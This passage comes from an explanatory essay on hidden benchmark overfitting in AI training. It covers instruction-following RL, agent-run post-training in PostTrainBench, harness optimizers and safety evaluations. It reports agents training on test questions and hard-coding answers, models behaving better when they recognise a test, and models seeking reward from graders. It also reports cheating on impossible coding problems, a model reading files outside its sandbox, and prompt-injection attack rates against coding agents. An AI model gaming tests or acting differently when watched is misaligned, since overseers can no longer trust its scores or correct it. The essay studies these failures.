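Other experiments in the paper show how narrow or broad such learning can be. In one, the researchers trained a model on the same types of constraint as IFEval but with different numbers. For example, the training limit might be 30 sentences where the test's limit was ten. This model consistently did worse on IFEval than one trained on numbers from the test's range. A third model, trained on a wider range that included the test's, did about as well as the second or better. Adding more of IFEval's own constraints to the training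 set improved results on IFEval but made little difference on IFBench.

*VerIF* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its training set had only five types of constraint, including length, keywords and style, yet the trained model improved on most types in IFEval, with larger gains on the types it was trained on. Training on a few types of constraint can therefore improve a fairly general ability to follow instructions, along with some skill that applies only to those types.

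After RL on constraints alone, the Tülu model's AlpacaEval score fell by 12.2 points, a decline that neither instruction test would reveal. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Their trained models tended to satisfy the constraint but write a worse recipe, because the grader rewarded only the constraint.

The Olmo 3 paper compares training on one kind of task with training on a mixture. When a 7B model was trained on IFEval-style tasks alone, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. With the mixture, it did about as well on IFEval and kept a high AlpacaEval score. The paper attributes this to the use of a language model to grade general chat replies, which meant that well-written answers were still rewarded. In each subject, the mixed run earned lower rewards during training than runs devoted to that subject,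 but did at least as well on the tests afterwards. The paper suggests that the specialised models had partly learned to exploit their graders.

A mixed set doesn't always prevent such losses. For Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, the final stage of RL raised IFEval from 87.3 to 88.8, IFBench from 36.3 to 39.7 and AIME'24 from 35.2 to 67.8. But AlpacaEval fell from 69.7 to 59.8, which a developer who looked only at the other three scores would have missed.

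### Two frontier models on real work

Outsiders have to look for familiarity in closed frontier models by comparing benchmark scores with performance on other work. Epoch AI made this comparison in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (17 November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Epoch also gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. On these tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, and none of the six models met the standard on any task.

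Closer preparation for the kinds of task in benchmarks could have produced Astra's pattern of scores, but Epoch's results don't show that it did. There are several other ways to explain them:

- **Different strengths.** An index reduces many scores to one number, so two models can tie on it while being good at different things. Epoch's tasks may simply have suited Fable better.
- **Skills that benchmarks rarely test.** Epoch found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A model that was better at revising its own drafts could do much better on such work without gaining much on questions with fixed answers.
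- **The set-up.** Tools, instructions and budgets can have larger effects than this, as the conflicting scores that Marie collected for one Claude model suggest.
- **Grading and sampling.** One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample of real work, and its graders may have preferred the way one model presents its results.

Some of Fable's lead on Epoch's work could also come from familiarity, just as a benchmark lead can, if Fable's training happened to include more data analysis and report writing.

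Epoch's comparison suggests that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ considerably in their value to a particular employer. To attribute the difference to the choice of training environments, one would also need to know how much each model improved on the benchmarks and on Epoch's tasks during post-training.

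## What changes when AI agents make the training choices?

AI agents, language models that can run commands and edit files, can now choose the training data and methods for other models. They can test many more versions than people can, so there are more chances for a score to rise through luck or narrow preparation for the test. But software can log every edit an agent makes and every score it receives, a record that human teams rarely keep. A researcher can also reset the agent and run the search again.

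In the simplest arrangement, which developers call autoresearch after an experiment by Karpathy, an agent changes a program, measures the result, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. On 500 questions, the best of 1,000 equally good models will score about 7.1 points too high by luck, compared with 4.1 points for the best of 20. Testing fifty times as many versions therefore less than doubles this error, provided they are all fixed in advance. But an agent designs each version after seeing the earlier scores, which can make exact scores misleading much faster. It can also work out what a test rewards and train a model for that.

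### Ten hours to raise one score

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the whole job of post-training. Each run pairs one of four small base models with one of seven benchmarks. The agent gets one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours, but no training data or starter code. Its only goal is to get the model's score on that benchmark as high as possible. It may run the benchmark during development and read the questions, but it may not train on them, alter the scoring program or start from a different model.

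Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average among the agents, 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the base models' developers had post-trained. The table gives averages over the four base models, and its bottom row gives more weight to benchmarks on which official post-training had brought smaller gains.

| Benchmark | Base models | Base models with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official versions |
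|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
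| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The rise from 7.5% to 23.2% looks large partly because base models often answer in the wrong format, as in the disputed Qwen experiments. With a few examples in the prompt and no chat formatting, the same models averaged 18.1% without training. The models trained by Opus 4.6 beat that average by 5.1 points, entirely because of function calling, where they led by 74.2 points. That benchmark has a weight of 0.0746, so it added 5.5 points to the average. On the other six benchmarks combined, the trained models did slightly worse than the untrained models given examples.

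The agents' most striking results came on BFCL, which tests a narrow skill with a strict format. A model reads a request and a description of a software function, then must write a call with exactly the right arguments. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's official version scored 67%. Another run trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for its official version. Agents also beat the official Gemma on GPQA, 33% to 31%, but each score on the 448 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

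The Gemma result shows how much a developer can raise one known score by optimizing for it alone. Google had built a general-purpose model, while the agent needed only a model that could write function calls. Rank and colleagues note that ten hours of training for one benchmark produces a less general model. They didn't test the new Gemma on other function-calling tasks or on ordinary conversation, so it's unclear how much of the 22-point lead comes from luck, familiarity with the format or wider ability.

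Luck probably played a small part in gains of this size. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training script for each task, and some other agents wrote only one or two, though agents could in principle try hundreds. In one run, the earlier Opus 4.5 raised Gemma from 0% to 37.3% on HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions. Opus 4.5 checked its last two models on 150 problems each. Even if it had picked the top scorer of eight equally good models on those problems, the score would have been only about 5.6 points too high.

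### Training on the test

Some agents broke the rule against training on test questions. Rank and colleagues had another AI agent inspect the code from each run, and replaced the score of any flagged run with the untrained model's score. In an extended set of runs, the inspecting agent raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied function-calling questions into its training script and labelled them with their sample numbers. In another run, it copied HumanEval problems and renamed the functions but left the logic and tests unchanged.

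GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent behind the 89% result, often trained on the function-calling test questions, which appear in a portion of the benchmark's public dataset mislabelled "train". It did so for three of the four base models. Under the scoring rule, the 89% should come from a run that passed inspection, but it is far from typical. The agent averaged 30.8% on function calling, with enormous variation between runs, partly because flagged runs counted as failures.

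Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may be better at finding ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had the highest average score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest average, 21.6%, and no flags, so the suggestion rests largely on one agent. The inspector can also miss cheating or flag runs where none occurred.

PostTrainBench lists as contamination one practice that is much closer to ordinary development than the others. Opus 4.6 identified the function-calling questions its model had failed, by sample number, and generated training examples aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the health benchmark's files, extracted the distribution of topics and the marking criteria, and wrote training data to match. Human teams do something similar when they study their model's benchmark failures before commissioning new tasks, and nobody inspects their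 work for contamination. The result is adaptive overfitting if the new examples closely copy the failed questions, and training on the test task if they share only the format and topics. PostTrainBench's final score can't distinguish these cases because it comes from the same benchmark the agent consulted while it worked.

### First place for GLM-5.2

Newer models have since moved to the top of the public leaderboard. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, ranked first, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, while Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did badly. GLM-5.2 ranked lower on other leaderboards he collected. It was fifth on Vals.ai, behind Fable, two Opus models and GPT-5.5, and between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on LiveBench. Mowshowitz wrote that he didn't know why the stronger models struggled.

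A small lead on this leaderboard is weak evidence that one model is better at post-training than another. For most of the agents that Rank and colleagues ran three times in the original paper, the average varied by about 2 to 4 points between repetitions. The software around the model made a larger difference, with GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaging 19.7% in OpenAI's own coding tool and 7.7% in an open-source alternative. GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 13.8% to 17.8% on a higher reasoning setting. Because a flagged run gets the untrained model's score, an agent can also drop in rank by cheating as well as by training badly. Any of these could have contributed to the surprising order, and none implies that GLM-5.2 cheated or that its developers had prepared it for this test.

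People also disagree about what the average score means. Epoch AI, which republishes the leaderboard, says the score reflects "broad post-training competence" because it covers four models and seven benchmarks. That fairly describes the agent, which has to succeed at several different tasks, but not the models it trains. Each of the 28 combinations produces a model specialized for one benchmark, and nobody checks whether the one trained for function calling can still do arithmetic. An agent could therefore top the leaderboard by being very good at preparing models for known tests.

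### What happens when new tasks arrive

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, added the check that PostTrainBench lacks. They studied optimizers, which are programs that improve an agent's harness (the instructions, tools and control code around a language model). The optimizers did no post-training on the model, GPT-5.5, but they chose between versions of the harness by score in much the same way.

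The study used 22 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work in a command-line terminal, and had two phases:

1. Each optimizer could run its agent 200 times while improving the harness for 12 tasks.
2. The researchers tested the result on those 12 tasks and on ten new ones.
3. Each optimizer got another 200 runs to improve its harness for all 22 tasks.
4. The researchers tested the agents on all 22 again.

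They counted two attempts at each task.

| Optimizer | First 12 tasks | Ten new tasks | All 22, before second phase | All 22, after second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 70% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

The paper gives a separate result for the new tasks only for RELAI-VCL, but the others can be calculated by subtraction. GEPA's agent, for example, succeeded in 17 of 24 attempts on the first tasks and 24 of 44 on all tasks, so it succeeded in 7 of 20 on the new ones.

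GEPA, which rewrites the agent's instructions, gained 8 points on the tasks it had practised but lost 15 on new ones. Meta Harness, which edits the control code, gained only 4 points at first, but its changes were general repairs, such as better detection of when a command has finished, and its agent did best on the new tasks. RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks something the agent could already do. Wang and colleagues credit this rule for RELAI-VCL's consistent results and describe the method's transfer as the strongest. RELAI-VCL did lead across all 22 tasks, but on the new tasks alone it was one attempt behind Meta Harness.

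These differences are too small to rank the optimizers. With 20 attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, and more if two attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. GEPA's loss on the new tasks amounts to three attempts. Wang and colleagues work for RELAI, which makes the winning optimizer, and they tested each method on a single sequence of tasks.

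GEPA's instructions are better evidence of overfitting than its scores. They grew from five lines to 103 in the first phase and 195 in the second, and much of the added text was lessons about particular named tasks. This comes close to contamination, because details of the test tasks ended up in the agent's prompt. Such lessons also wouldn't fit into the short prompts used in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*.

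### How far validation scores overstate the gain

In a larger study, *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six research agents 18 machine-learning tasks, such as making a classifier more robust or protecting the privacy of its training data. Each agent had 100 steps to improve an existing program and saw only validation scores. The software then ran the version with the best validation score once on a hidden test. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and repeated every task three times, for a total of 324 runs.

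The table gives the average gain on the hidden test and the average gap between the validation and test gains, both as a percentage of the distance between the worst and best possible scores.

| Agent | Gain on hidden test | Gap between validation and test gains |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 19.3% | 2.5% |
| Autoresearch | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| AIDE | 17.8% | 2.7% |
| OpenEvolve | 15.1% | 4.5% |
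| The AI Scientist v1 | 13.2% | 3.6% |
| AIRA | 13.2% | 4.0% |

Zou and colleagues ignored the direction of the gap, so a test gain above the validation gain counts as much as one below it. The average overstatement is therefore at most the figures in the last column, and probably smaller. However, they counted any result below the starting program as zero, which hides part of the damage when a change lowered the test score. Even so, after 100 steps of search, most of the measured improvement carried over to unseen data. The hidden test uses the same task as the validation data, so the result concerns only adaptive overfitting.

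A 2025 experiment with agents in Kaggle competitions, described in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), had suggested a bigger problem. Choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That figure overstates the damage from overfitting, because an entry chosen by its test score also benefits from luck on the test.

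Hambardzumyan and colleagues built a system that divides the labelled data once, at random. Agents train on 80%, receive scores from a hidden 10%, and never get feedback from the remaining 10%, which is used to make the final choice. The system's average position on the competition leaderboards improved from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72, so longer search didn't make it worse. They conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorised data, had caused the earlier "overfitting". Better software can prevent some of that noise, which came from software errors and from judging different candidates on different random splits. But keeping a candidate whose score was lucky is also a form of overfitting, even if no program has memorised anything.

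### What a log can count

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write a program that uses an error-prone transcript to identify which verses of the Quran someone has recited. Each agent had three runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour. The agents had to save every experiment as a separate version with its score, so the record is complete and anyone can replay the search.

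In the first study, the agents saw the whole evaluation set. Codex reached an average error score of 0.007, about a tenth of Claude's 0.078. But Codex's final programs contained 19 to 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, mostly as answers to particular recordings, while Claude's contained none. The researchers could count the verse numbers with a simple script because each has six digits. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) also finds that language models searching for better programs fit their code to the benchmark's particular settings, even though no prompt encourages it.

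For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues added a held-out test set, told the agents about it, removed the expected answers from failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised answers disappeared. On the held-out recordings, Codex's error in finding and separating verses was 0.085 and Claude's was 0.121, although Codex accepted one recording that it should have rejected. Codex, which had overfitted more in the first study, therefore wrote the better general method in the second. The researchers made all four changes at once, so they can't say which change stopped the memorising.

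With records like these, outsiders can count the versions tried instead of guessing, so they can tell whether a score is the best of three or the best of 30. They can also retest both the rejected versions and the winner. Sun and colleagues relied on such a record to work out how many accepted changes had brought no real improvement. No published account of a human team's post-training is as complete.

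Counting scored versions misses some choices. An agent that reads a model's failures on a benchmark and then trains one new model has made many decisions that depend on the test, as in Gelman and Loken's forking paths, but the log contains only one new score. Reading the agent's files and commands can reveal some of these decisions. People also choose the benchmark, the time limit and the agent, and they may publish only the best of several searches. The agent's log doesn't record those decisions, so there is a record of them only if people keep their own log.

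Resetting an agent allows a more direct test. A researcher could start two copies of the agent from the same point, show each one scores from a different half of a benchmark, and then test both final models on both halves. Each model's average advantage on the half its agent saw, over enough repetitions, would measure how far the search fitted particular questions. Nobody can repeat a human team's year of work like this, but a PostTrainBench run costs at most about $30 in GPU time. The copies must also be kept separate. Some of Askarbekuly and colleagues' agents read the work of parallel runs through shared version history, or left notes for "future runs" in memory that survived the reset. Even separate copies would share whatever the agent's underlying model had learned about the benchmark in its own training.

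## Can safety evaluations be overfitted in the same way?

Developers can overfit a safety evaluation in the same two ways as a capability benchmark. They can keep a model version that did well on particular scenarios by luck, or prepare the model for the kind of scenario the test contains. The consequences can be worse, because while an inflated capability score disappoints users, an understated misbehaviour rate can hide a hazard, such as a model that leaks private data or destroys records. A model may also recognise a safety test and behave better for that reason, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Unlike in an arithmetic test, where the model would still have to get the sums right, it then only has to refrain from misbehaving while the test lasts.

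### How a measured rate can fall

Suppose a team puts 20 versions of a model through 100 scenarios that tempt it to misbehave, and every version would misbehave in 5% of all such scenarios. The version that scores best will, on average, misbehave in 1.4 of the 100. If the team releases that version and reports its score, the reported rate will on average be less than a third of the true rate.

Selection can also bias a safety evaluation toward caution. According to the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the testing report published with the model, Anthropic considered the scores of every checkpoint it had tested when it judged dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. A score that was high by chance would therefore have made the model look more dangerous.

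Evaluation awareness adds a different error. If a model recognises a share *a* of the test scenarios, then

measured rate = *a* × rate when it recognises a test + (1 − *a*) × rate when it doesn't

A model might never misbehave in tests it recognises, but misbehave in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. If it recognises 80% of the test scenarios, the team measures a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If more training raises that share to 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, although the model behaves no better in real use. Fresh scenarios of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because the model would recognise them too. Even a differently built test would miss it if the scenarios still looked artificial.

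### The dispute over Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In Anthropic's automated audits, an AI agent invents scenarios and tries to get the model to misbehave. Sonnet 4.5's overall score for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions, was less than half that of its predecessor, Sonnet 4. But in about 13% of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused to go along with the scenario or said it looked like a test.

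Outside testers saw the same pattern. Sonnet 4.5 made unprompted remarks of this kind in 16.6% of scenarios run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the models directly whether a situation was a test, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models, so it may have been more likely to say it suspected a test rather than better at recognizing one. Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, found no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5 in its tasks, compared with rates of up to 12% in other models, but could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the result.

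Anthropic's researchers then compared an early checkpoint of the model with the final one and found that internal patterns associated with fake or fictional content had become much more active on the misconduct tests. They suppressed these and related patterns one at a time and reran the tests.

| Test | Remarked on being tested, normally | Misaligned, normally | Misaligned, with a pattern suppressed | Misaligned, Sonnet 4 |
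|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | |

On the invented temptations, suppressing random patterns of the same strength caused no misaligned actions, so general disruption probably didn't cause the increase. Suppressing most of the relevant patterns also had little or no effect on behavior. The effect was larger on an earlier checkpoint, which in some cases misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 under suppression. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness probably accounted for part of the improvement during training, and that the model had also improved in other ways.

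That autumn, critics on the forum LessWrong argued that Anthropic had caused the problem by training the model on environments that resembled its alignment tests. On this view, Sonnet 4.5 had learned what a test scenario looks like and which response earns a good score. The system card partly supports this. Anthropic wrote that it didn't fully understand where the behaviour came from, but expected it to be related to an expansion of its harmlessness training, which now covered conduct broadly similar to some of what it tested. In the training records, its reviewers also found remarks about being tested, mostly in environments about high-stakes decisions by AI agents. If the critics were right, Anthropic was training on the test task, because the model could learn the signs of a test without seeing any test items.

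Anthropic argued in its defence that the model behaved much the same in late training, in testing, and in pilot use inside and outside the company. The scenarios that prompted the model's remarks would also have seemed suspicious to a human reader, and many subtler ones prompted none. The news site Transformer, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, likewise wrote that the results didn't suggest the model was secretly misaligned.

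The pilot evidence is reassuring about ordinary work but weaker for rare situations, because a coding assistant seldom has the chance to delete incriminating files unobserved in everyday use. The suppression experiment addresses the question more directly. It suggests that the model would have behaved about as well as its predecessor, or better, even without being aware that it was being tested. But the researchers could not be sure that they had removed all of that awareness, or that the patterns they suppressed were unrelated to ethical behaviour.

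### Keeping the tests out of training

Anthropic's next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, provided a partial test of the critics' explanation. According to its *System Card* (November 2025), Anthropic removed the kinds of training environment it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness. Opus 4.5 never trained on honeypots, scenarios that deliberately offer a chance for serious misconduct. An early checkpoint remarked less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested. But the remarks became more frequent as training went on, and the finished model made them about as often as Sonnet 4.5.

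Environments that resemble the tests are therefore not the only source of evaluation awareness. Anthropic suspected another part of the training, which taught the model to think about why a user might be asking something. A model that does this will sometimes conclude that the user is testing it. The Sonnet 4.5 environments may still have had their own effect. When researchers suppressed awareness in Opus 4.5, its conduct worsened only slightly. Anthropic judged that awareness affected this model's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's, although the two experiments used different methods.

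Opus 4.5 had learned something about how developers grade it. Researchers had the model continue some test transcripts by writing the user's messages instead of its own. It sometimes wrote that the conversation was a test, and in rare cases it wrote instructions for grading the transcript.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Its internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. For Opus 4.8, two measures of this awareness disagreed. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that Anthropic found more such remarks than in other recent models, while its auditing tool Petri gave the opposite result. Anthropic rejected the more flattering Petri result, but a less cautious company could have defended accepting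 it. Another critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, argues that the card still underestimates evaluation awareness, and that its AI evaluators, drawn largely from the same family of models, may share the same blind spots.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, none of the card's alignment evaluations use the tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs used in training, except where noted. Many also cover behaviour that the training doesn't directly target. This rules out close copies, but the training scenarios and the tests may still share broad themes, such as an agent that finds evidence of fraud in an inbox.

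The same card gives a reason not to rely too much on internal tests, even those well separated from training. Outside evaluators, rather than these tests, caught several recent incidents, including one in which the new model exploited a flaw to read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

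### Fifty examples and a privacy problem

Keeping test-like data out of training leaves a real fault in place if that data would have corrected it. For example, in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on about 1,000 examples of good advice on keeping and sharing data, such as research data that other scientists might need. They then asked the models about situations where the same advice would be wrong, such as what a mobile app should do with its users' records. An AI judge classed between 0.2% and 2.4% of the answers as misaligned before the fine-tuning, and between 11.9% and 31.2% afterwards.

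General tests gave little sign of this. The results for one of the four models, Llama-3-8B, are typical:

| Questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 2.2% | 28.2% |
| Gender equality | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Physical safety | 20.9% | 10.4% |
| Standard questions for detecting broad misalignment | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| XSTest, safe requests that may look unsafe | 0.4% | 0.0% |
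| WildJailbreak, harmless requests in suspicious wording | 3.3% | 3.8% |

The researchers next tried to prevent the problem by mixing other examples into the training data. Even 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help, but examples from the evaluation's own domain did. The researchers wrote good answers to some of the privacy questions and tested the models on the rest. Adding 50 of the good answers to the training data reduced misalignment to about the rate of the original models.

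If those 50 examples fixed a real fault, a model should now also protect privacy when it works as an agent and has to decide whether to copy a customer's file. But it may have learned only to add a sentence about consent when answering questions of this form, in which case the examples mainly raised its test score. The study can't distinguish these cases because its training and test questions came from one set, which the same model generated with the same method. The improvement held on new questions of the same kind, but training on the test task would also produce that result.

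The evidence about mechanism is mixed. Fine-tuning had shifted the models' internal representations of privacy questions in much the same direction as those of the research questions. A few good answers about privacy could plausibly teach a model to keep the two contexts apart, which would be a real correction. However, rewording the privacy questions reduced misalignment, though it stayed well above the original rate. The models' answers therefore depended partly on wording, and the repair might too.

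A larger difficulty is that a developer may not know which contexts a dataset has damaged, whereas Bakman and colleagues knew which ones to test. They found a similar effect in Dolly, an existing training dataset, by picking out 391 examples in which the user wants to choose between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if worried about flat tyres. Training on these led to more unfair answers to questions about choosing between groups of people, for example by age or disability, than training on 391 random examples did. If a developer corrects only the contexts its tests cover, its scores will return to normal while other faults remain.

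### More environments and the habit of pleasing the grader

A larger and more varied set of training environments, often proposed as the cure for narrow training, should make it harder for a model to succeed through habits that suit only one test. But the model can still learn to score well with graders in general, because every RL environment has one.

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, which tested whether a model follows its grader or its users and developers. A grader usually favours the same behaviour as the user, so the model's behaviour doesn't show which one it is following. The researchers took checkpoints from different stages of one RL run of OpenAI's o3 that had included no safety training. They taught each checkpoint that its grader favoured one behaviour and its users or developers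 another, then observed which it followed. Later checkpoints tended more towards the behaviour the grader favoured.

This was one training run of one model, and safety training might have changed the result. But if a released model had the same tendency, it would do well on any safety test it took to be graded, and its score would be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of a scenario's story. It considers metagaming harmless in itself but thinks a model would need it to get around safety training. It also warns that metagaming may not stay visible in a model's written reasoning.

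The order of training also matters. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that already reasoned explicitly about reward before alignment training began. Such a model might work out what the new graders reward rather than adopt the intended values.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues (2026), gives a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during RL. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A hypothetical run of 100,000 attempts shows why this is plausible. Split evenly, the run gives 10,000 attempts to each of ten environments, but only 100 to each of 1,000. A trick that works in only one of the 1,000 environments can earn a reward at most 100 times, while working out what the grader checks and supplying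 exactly that could earn a reward in any of the 100,000 attempts.

Variety in training should also strengthen habits such as reading instructions carefully and checking one's work, because they help in almost every environment. The prediction therefore isn't an argument for narrow training. The effect of adding environments depends on how often their graders reward something other than what the developer wanted. Adding environments with accurate graders should mostly help, while adding many hastily built ones could teach a model that it can score well without doing the intended task.

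Anthropic found that some training environments in which Mythos 5.1 operated a computer had accidentally rewarded it for guessing login details. Related cheating then spread to held-out environments. The company audited every environment in that part of the training mix and removed the faulty ones from later runs.

People disagree about how far this describes models in everyday use. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* includes the argument that a model that always sought reward would be far less useful than the models people work with, because it would waste enormous effort on strategies that make sense only in training. A critic replied that this argument relied too much on personal experience, and that other users had found current models less trustworthy. Both could be partly right if models seek reward mainly when they think someone is grading them. In that case, safety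 tests would be a particularly poor guide to ordinary use.

### Training against known failures

One reply to these worries is that safety work should include training against known failures. If a company discovers that its model leaks private data, it should train the model to stop, and the training data will naturally resemble the test that revealed the leak. Leaving that data out just to keep the test uncontaminated would put accurate measurement ahead of protecting users.

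Some of this training appears to work very well. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that scheming, in which a model covertly works against its instructions, fell about thirtyfold in o3 and o4-mini after training. The method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. However, the size of the improvement is uncertain because the models also became more aware of their situation. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, another FAR.AI talk, removing a model's awareness increases covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduces it.

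The reply justifies the training, but not the use of the same test to show that the training worked. Anthropic's figures for cheating on programming tasks show how much the choice of test can matter. For the first set in the table, the company chose hard problems from the training distribution because earlier models had often cheated on them. The second set consists of problems with no honest solution, where the right response is to give up.

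| Model | Problems like those in training | Impossible problems | Impossible problems, with a warning not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14% | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 30% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 55% | 35% |

Opus 4.5 had the best result on the first set, with a cheating rate of zero, but it cheated almost twice as often as Haiku 4.5 on the impossible problems. If its odds of cheating had fallen by the same factor on both sets compared with Opus 4.1, its rate on the first set would have been about 5%. This isn't proof of overfitting, because the models differ in many other ways and impossible problems are more likely to elicit cheating, but the model clearly hadn't stopped cheating, despite its result on the first set.

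An unseen evaluation would support a claim that a model has become safer only if it showed a comparable improvement in situations that differ from the training scenarios in more than their details. The improvement would also have to appear where the model has no reason to suspect a test, or at least be larger than any increase in its awareness of being tested could explain. It isn't enough that the model doesn't mention testing, because suppressing a pattern associated with testing changed Sonnet 4.5's behavior even in a scenario where it hadn't mentioned a test.

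The evaluation must also be large enough to detect rare failures. Even if a model can't tell that it is being tested, zero failures in 100 independent scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3%, at 95% confidence. While monitoring Mythos 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic caught the model working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent trials with no failures.

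For misuse, the evaluation also needs attackers that the developer hasn't already faced. The company Gray Swan tests whether malicious instructions hidden in files or other material can take over a coding agent. Without the additional safeguards that Anthropic can apply, its older automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% against Claude Sonnet 5. A newer attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% and 19.47% of attempts, respectively, on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards the newer attacker as a stress test harsher than realistic conditions, but the low rates depended heavily on the choice of attacker.

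## How can hidden overfitting be detected and limited?

Researchers can look for adaptive overfitting by checking whether a gain persists on new test items of the same kind. They can look for training on the test task by checking whether the gain extends to different tasks that need the same skill. Both comparisons need more test items than many benchmarks have. Most safeguards limit only adaptive overfitting, because they restrict how developers use scores but still let them train on tasks that resemble the test.

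### Fresh items, then the same skill in another form

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, use two terms from psychological testing that fit these comparisons. A score has internal validity if it is close to what the model would get on the whole population the test items came from. Reusing the test can undermine this. A score has external validity if it still holds after relevant changes to the benchmark. The calendar team's 55% has internal validity as a score for short Python repairs, but little external validity as a measure of finding faults in software generally.

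Fresh items are informative only if they match the old ones. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, wrote new questions for part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The new questions had to pass four checks:

1. Language models that predate TruthfulQA did about equally well on the old and new questions.
2. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart did no better than chance.
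3. A statistical comparison of the questions' meanings found no difference between the sets.
4. People shown two old questions and one new one could not pick out the new one. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, and guessing would give 33.3%.

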